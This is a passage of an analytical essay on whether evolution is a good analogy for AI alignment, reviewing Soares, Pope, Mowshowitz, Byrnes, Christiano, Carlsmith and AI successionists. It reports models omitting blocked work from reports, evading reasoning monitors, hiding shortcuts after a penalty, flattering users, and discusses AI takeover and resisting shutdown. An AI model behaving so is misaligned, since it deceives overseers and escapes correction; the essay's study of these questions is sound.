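*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a better objection, which holds even if nobody cares about fitness. Natural selection changes genomes, and a genome only roughly specifies a brain, which then learns from its surroundings. The essay considers it impossible for a genome to guarantee that every adult holds one very abstract goal in every environment. AI training adjusts the network itself, which is more like editing the brain. If selection failed at an impossible task, its failure is weak evidence that engineers will fail at an easier one. The comparison would be more relevant if engineers tried to give an AI a goal by choosing only the size and layout of its network, but nobody does this.

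The essay still accepts a weak conclusion, that a process which selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. It argues that the comparison supports nothing stronger, and that direct observation of AI systems now outweighs it, just as a casualty count from a particular war outweighs an average over past wars. That rule is good when the observations come from the kind of system in question, but Soares would reply that they do not, because every AI tested so far predates the turn.

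### Whether the human leap predicts one in AI

Soares's forecast also relies on the speed of human progress. Some people objected that by the time one group's AI became dangerous, other groups would have AIs nearly as good. He replied by pointing out that measures such as animals' top speed, altitude and cargo had changed slowly for a very long time, then rose steeply once humans built machines.

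Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) offers an explanation for this. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans began to use culture to pass on part of what they learned. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. On this account, human brains had improved smoothly, and progress exploded because culture removed one enormous inefficiency, the loss of each generation's learning.

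Pope argues that AI developers have no such waste to remove. They put most of their computing power into training one large network, and don't run billions of learning steps, delete the result, and then make one small change to the design. He still thinks progress could be rapid if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data, but expects it to be less abrupt and to leave room for experiments. He also lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent technical advances, and expects no catastrophic conflict in any pairing of a method with an advance.

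Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) takes up the exception, comparing an AI that improves AI research to people who find better ways to teach other people, the mechanism that Pope holds responsible for the human leap. If many fast copies of an AI could do the work of human researchers, Mowshowitz sees no reason why progress would not speed up by orders of magnitude. This route is no longer only speculation, as OpenAI has rated its model GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in capability for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released to the public with that rating.

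Mowshowitz also argues that the human case must be some evidence about AI. If civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously pursued fitness, everyone would find that reassuring about AI. Since the opposite happened, it should be at least slightly worrying.

Pope replied with an argument about probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that learning systems in general tend to make sudden leaps, and that this tendency would have made the human leap certain. If the leap had only a 10% chance of happening without the tendency, the fact that it happened should raise their estimate from 50% to 91% (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05)). Pope thinks culture made the leap nearly certain either way, which would leave the estimate at about 50%. His reasoning is valid, and it answers Mowshowitz's argument if he is right about the history. But the conclusion is sensitive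 to that history, since the estimate would rise to 67% if the leap had a 50% chance of happening without the tendency.

Another reply to Pope disputed that history. Many animals pass things on without genes, by teaching, imitation or changes to their surroundings, and about a tenth of the neurons in certain regions of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches the same act. If passing on more learning was so valuable and the equipment for it existed, it is odd that evolution took so long to produce more of it. Perhaps the important event was the start of cultural evolution, a second and faster search for useful ideas. One reader answered that animals' ways of passing things on are very weak compared with speech, and that imitation conveys how to do something but not why it works. The reader has a point, but nobody has shown which change set off the human leap,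 so Pope is not entitled to assume that the leap was nearly certain if his explanation is right. The leap is still evidence for Soares's view, but much weaker evidence than he thinks.

### A designer who went away

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. But he thinks Pope explains only one of three ingredients of human progress. The three are producing and sharing ideas, selecting the ones that make sense, and continuing to build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. Pope compares humans and language models mainly on how they share ideas, which language models already do well. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that publicly available models did not yet have all three ingredients to any significant degree. He expects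 AI's abilities to change sharply when they do, though probably over a longer period than a single training run.

Computers can check formal mathematical proofs, so an AI can practice on proofs and learn which ones are valid. No program can check ideas this way in law, business or philosophy, where people rely on their sense of whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes thinks this sense can improve even without outside confirmation, and that an AI would need something like it to make open-ended progress in such fields.

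He replaces natural selection with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev wants humans to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives, such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sweet food, and adjusts the design based on how groups of them fare in Africa. Then she leaves, and returns in 2025 to find people taking hormonal birth control, using drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and satisfying their urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

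Ev corresponds to the programmers who will build a future AI, and a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the AI's training. This avoids the objection about genomes and brains, because Ev designs the drives and the learning process, as programmers do, and the adult is the trained system. It also gives the story a designer with intentions. Byrnes declines to say whether Ev would be pleased, because she is fictional and readers can give her any goal. If people replaced DNA with some other molecule, she might be delighted or horrified. He thinks this makes the dispute between Soares and Cannell impossible to settle, and he draws the more modest lesson that Ev would be surprised. Her humans created most of the situations in which their drives misfired, and she could not have tested those drives on inventions that did not exist yet.

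The story has an obvious weakness as a guide to AI, because Ev left for 100,000 years, whereas engineers can watch their systems, inspect their inner workings and correct them. Byrnes calls this difference important. Optimists such as Beren Millidge add that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it, so an AI could learn human preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes, for example, is firmly against making a super-plague, though he has no idea how to make one. An AI that reliably cared about such preferences could apply them to new inventions.

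Byrnes doubts the word "reliably". An AI that keeps discovering new options and ways of thinking may reinterpret what it was trained to care about, and people may stop checking its work closely because doing so is slow. He thinks the problem of keeping such an AI to its assigned task is neither solved by default nor hopeless, though he leans toward pessimism overall. I find no position in the dispute better supported than his. The human case shows how a creature's inventions can stop its drives from producing their original results, but Ev never tried most of the precautions available to engineers.

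### A test from November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests of that earlier model, such actions included unauthorized transactions and data loss. But in two other tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

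Soares predicted improving scores followed by a sudden failure, so the workplace result hardly tests his forecast, though it counts a little against the idea that alignment gets steadily worse as ability grows. The omissions do not confirm his forecast either. Failing to report a missing file is very different from resisting shutdown, and a model might do it because training rewarded reports that sounded successful, without having any goal of its own to protect.

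Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is gloomier about the scores. He expects alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he sees similar results from a more capable model as a step backward. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives him some support. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognizes a test may behave better there than it would at work. But in his 2023 reply to Pope, Mowshowitz granted that the success of alignment methods on existing models was some good news, because they could have failed. The workplace test results are likewise some good news, but they are better evidence about the next similar model than about one that can invent options its testers never considered.

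## Ice cream, squirrels and the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares retold the argument from evolution for general readers in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For". They argued that an AI's makers will fail to give it the goal they want, and they put more weight than the early essays had on the further claim that the makers will be unable to predict which goal it ends up with.

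To show why, they imagine aliens who have studied human evolution closely. The aliens know that taste buds guided our ancestors toward fat and sugar, which supply energy, and toward salt, which the body needs. They might well predict that people with advanced technology would want bear fat covered in honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. Instead, supermarkets sell ice cream, which fits what the aliens know no better than bear fat does. Similarly, engineers could know a lot about an AI's training and still not know what it would do if it controlled the future.

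### How the example changed

In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky had used ice cream to make a different point, that nothing in our ancestors' environment combined so much sugar, fat and salt. A reader who had always found the example frustrating replied that anyone who hunted gazelles and raided beehives could have combined animal fat with honey. Honey is 82% sugar, and the reader counted animal fat as 100% fat with 0.15% salt.

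| Food | Sugar | Fat | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 20% | 10% | 0.08% |
| Half honey, half animal fat | 41% | 50% | 0.075% |
| 30% honey, 70% animal fat | 25% | 70% | 0.1% |

The equal mixture has twice the sugar of ice cream and five times the fat, but slightly less salt. The fattier mixture has more sugar, fat and salt than ice cream.

Yudkowsky, who apparently wrote the reply, conceded the point but argued that the analogy still held and was even more meaningful, though harder to explain to a general audience. People ended up preferring a food that did not exist in the ancestral environment, lacks nutrients their ancestors' food reliably contained, and has to be cold. Almost nobody could have predicted the coldness from a list of what ancestral humans needed.

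The ice cream example originally showed modern food pushing a drive past anything it had evolved to handle. It now shows that outsiders would have guessed wrong about what people eat, since people pass over the most extreme mixture of sugar, fat and salt for something milder. Another commenter offered a speculative link between the two versions. Melted ice cream and lukewarm cola taste too sweet, so perhaps humans evolved to reject very sweet food, and cold dulls the taste enough to keep them from rejecting it while the sugar still reaches the blood.

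In November 2025 a blogger tested the aliens' prediction by serving rendered bear fat with honey and salt flakes to about ten people at a writing residency. Of the six who filled in a survey, three rated ice cream higher, two rated the bear fat higher, and one gave both a 10. Both averaged 8.5. The tasters were curious enough to try bear fat and were comparing it with their memory of ice cream, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

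Yudkowsky suspected that some of his admirers were keen to prove him wrong. He asked why nobody was getting rich from the snack if a third of tasters really preferred it to ice cream. Readers pointed out that bears are much harder to farm than cattle. One reader thought that aliens would have ruled out bears for that reason after five minutes' thought, and predicted cream and plant sugar instead. The aliens might also have worked out that people feel sick after a meal of pure fat, whereas cream is mixed with water and easier to digest. Another reader replied, correctly, that such explanations come easily once you know the answer. A fairer test would be to predict a human taste without having heard of it.

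The blogger thought Yudkowsky's argument still had some merit, because knowing what people would enjoy is different from knowing what they will mass-produce. With a powerful AI, the second kind of knowledge is what matters. But the tasting suggests that some of the unpredictability in the book's example comes from how little the aliens considered. Engineers who studied an AI's circumstances as well as its training might make better predictions than the aliens did.

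### The squirrel and the flattering chatbot

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use a squirrel to explain why training tends to produce substitutes for the intended goal. Squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, and over time the urge became a compulsion. A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes could also hide nuts as part of a plan to live until spring, and it would probably do it better. A few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide. But the urge had to come first because the squirrel's ancestors, like the early animals in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, could not plan that far ahead.

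They give a similar example about beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, like evolution, strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score right away. Their example is a chatbot that flatters people. If engineers could build in the goal of making the user's life better, the chatbot would give praise when it expected praise to help. Developers seem instead to have produced something closer to the squirrel's urge, an impulse to flatter that continues even when the user is at risk of psychosis. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a chatbot capable of long-term planning would still have this problem, because the goal of helping people and the goal of getting people to say it helped would fit its training data equally well.

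The squirrel and the chatbot differ in what was rewarded, however. Selection always depended on the actual number of descendants, and it still produced an animal that wanted to hide nuts. Developers measured whether people approved of the chatbots' answers, rather than whether the chatbots improved anyone's life, and people approve of flattery. So the chatbot is good evidence that engineers can reward the wrong thing, but weaker evidence that rewarding the right thing would also fail. The book's argument depends on both claims, because developers can try to correct a bad measure once they notice it.

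Yudkowsky and Soares think it fairly likely that future AIs will pass through a squirrel-like stage, but they don't insist on it. Their broader claim is that any method of growing a superintelligence will run into complications, including ones with no parallel in biology.

### Penalizing what evolution never met

Pope answered the ice cream example in 2023, two years before the book. He thinks ordinary reinforcement learning, in which reward makes a behavior more likely, explains the whole case. Evolution gave people circuits that respond to sugar and fat. When somebody eats ice cream, these circuits produce a reward, and the person becomes more inclined to seek out ice cream. Evolution could not select against this because ice cream did not exist yet. AI developers can penalize bad actions during training, so Pope advises them to avoid rewarding AIs for such actions. He grants that this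 may be hard, because developers often use a second network to give the rewards and do not know exactly which actions it rewards.

He also argues that modern humans are the wrong comparison for an AI in use. Developers train a network on one set of situations and then use that same network in others. Each human child, however, starts learning afresh, so a modern child and an ancestral one are two learners with different experiences, rather than one person trained on the savanna and then moved to a city. We should therefore expect their tastes to differ more than a single trained network's behavior would between training and use. This argument does weaken the comparison, but less so for an AI that keeps learning after its release, since it will have new experiences that its developers did not choose.

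A developer can penalize only what the scoring process detects. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets monitors look for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

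*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and Google did not use it in any released model. Features of the model's solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common, so a decline in cheating does not explain why the model talked about it less. In a similar run where the scoring process had no access to the reasoning, the model talked about cheating roughly as much as before, so the penalty likely caused the drop.

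Pope could fairly say that Google got what it rewarded, since training penalized talk about shortcuts and that talk declined. Google also noticed the problem, which natural selection could not have done, and cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning. But the developers had not meant to apply this penalty, and a monitor that only read the reasoning would have reported an improvement. These figures don't show that the model wanted to hide anything.

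Cheating is not getting steadily worse, either. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks.

### Breeding dogs

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the developers of modern AI play the role of natural selection. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already rejected this comparison in 2022, because developers can shape training deliberately. He considers animal breeding a better comparison. If people bred humans to be friendly and accept correction, he thinks those humans would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully ran the breeding program, it might break down only at abilities far beyond ours.

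A later post develops the comparison with dogs. Over about ten thousand years alongside people, dogs evolved smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds rarely attack unprovoked. The post argues that gradient descent should work better than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation while gradient descent adjusts every number in the network. Its author still doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe. It might love its owners but still replace humanity with better owners who never get tired of playing.

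A MIRI staff member, speaking only for himself, replied to Christiano's objection with the example of tigers, which are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection made them hard for deer to see but left them conspicuous to any animal with human color vision, which did not matter until such an animal came along. He expects AI training to work the same way, improving whatever developers test and leaving everything else free to vary. Dog breeders have an advantage that AI developers lack, because they start from a dog and every result is still recognizably a dog, yet even they could not produce pugs without breathing problems.

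In chapter 4 of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that training an AI twice might give it different preferences each time. One critic answered that this makes training sound far more chaotic than it is. Draxler and colleagues found in 2018 that separate training runs tend to reach solutions connected by a path along which performance stays good. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that different models often represent information so similarly that one can use another's representations without extra training. The critic also asked how developers could turn raw language models into useful assistants if the results of training were unpredictable.

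This objection is strong against the claim about unpredictability but much weaker against the warning, because a regular process can reliably produce the wrong result, as the tiger's color shows. The critic accepts that the danger is real but disputes the book's explanation of it. He mainly fears a time when AIs train other AIs on data that people have no time to check. If networks do learn what is in their training data, the hard problem is choosing the data, and the slogan that you don't get what you train for misdirects researchers.

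### Concepts that came from human text

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but speaks for himself on this subject, raised a different objection in a December 2025 talk. He argued that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that could become a goal, whereas pretraining gives a language model concepts, such as goodness and helpfulness, that could.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that having a concept is different from caring about it. A language model, like many people, can explain genetic fitness very well without wanting to spread anyone's genes. Carlsmith grants that AI motives may turn out strange. In one set of OpenAI transcripts, a model deciding whether to cheat kept repeating phrases about "illusions" and "disclaim marinade". But he thinks people who treat such oddities as evidence of alien motives should also count the many times models behave like reasonable human assistants.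 Having the relevant concepts doesn't guarantee a good result, but it removes the main obstacle that kept selection from producing a creature that wanted fitness.

Carlsmith doubts even more that strange motives would be enough for catastrophe. An image classifier may mistake a subtly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, and still be reliable on ordinary photographs. Similarly, an AI with strange motives will behave strangely in some situations, but this leads to disaster only if it tries to seize power in the situations that matter, and succeeds. As in his earlier essay, Carlsmith questions the assumption that one AI will rule everything, and he would rather developers build systems that follow instructions safely.

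A listener objected that superintelligence might inevitably lead to such a ruler. Carlsmith answered that a safe alternative may be possible, but he admitted that developers would have to find a way around the conflict between pursuing long-term goals and accepting shutdown. Soares's forecast of a sharp left turn implies that they will not find one in time. Neither man has shown that he is right, but Carlsmith has identified a gap in the evolutionary comparison. The fact that humans often depart from genetic fitness does not alone establish how much harm a differently motivated AI would do.

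### People who would welcome a successor

In the last footnote of the supplement's page on proxies, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people have no obligation to serve evolution's "aim" by giving up love and becoming fitness-maximizers, and should celebrate that beings who cherish love came into existence at all. By the same reasoning, an AI would have no duty to do what its makers intended merely because they intended it. The case against building one therefore has to rest on what it would do, judged by the values people hold, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 and 2009.

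Some people reply that those values are too narrow. Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. He reasons that humans succeeded many earlier forms of life and that it is arrogant to think ours should last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the supplement. They also quote a New York Times account of a conversation in which Google co-founder Larry Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. When Elon Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist".

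Sutton also has a gentler argument. In an interview that Slashdot excerpted in *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button that turns off a child who does something wrong. He also sees nothing sacred about human DNA.

Such views have an organized following. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the gathering that he wanted AI to remain a tool. The organizer, Dan Faggella, called Carson brave for entering probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. According to Vox, these "AI successionists" think that AIs could become our moral superiors, and that if they do, holding them back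 or training them to share human values would be wrong, just as it would be wrong for a worse person to control a better one.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides how many others in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over from our species. Many of them reject successionism only because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a more resigned employee of a large AI lab, who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule people permanently. He does not prefer this outcome, but he fears it less than everyone's death.

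Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the successionists' case. They call their own values cosmopolitan and care about other minds, even if those minds run on transistors and want nothing that humans want. They would hate to see people enslave machines that can feel. They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, and that locking the future into twenty-first-century values would be dystopian. They disagree with the successionists about what a hastily built superintelligence would be like. They argue that it might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would probably have no wish to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. It would want resources for its own purposes and leave no room for anyone else's, so they think handing it the future would not produce a varied one.

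Soares illustrates this with a 2023 parable. An engineer who values complexity is reassured that an AI's values will be complex. The AI then burns everyone for fuel, along with the children of alien civilizations, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches. The shows are complex in the technical sense because no two puppets ever say the same thing.

The reply works well against Page's remark as the newspaper reported it, because winning a competition for resources proves only that the winner was good at competing. It also answers Sutton's comparison with children, because parents' reasons for trusting that a child will grow up to care about other people come largely from the biology they share with the child. The reply is less decisive against someone who wants only a *worthy* successor, since that person already agrees that an AI could be unworthy. The remaining dispute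 is over whether developers could recognize a worthy successor and how long they should wait before trying to build one.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their expectation partly on the claim that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan. But developers do not pick minds at random, and if Carlsmith is right that pretraining makes human concepts available as goals, a successor that values other minds also becomes more likely. Anyone who finds this encouraging still has to explain why the people alive now should die to make way for such a successor, and an AI that was morally superior to us would presumably not want to kill them.
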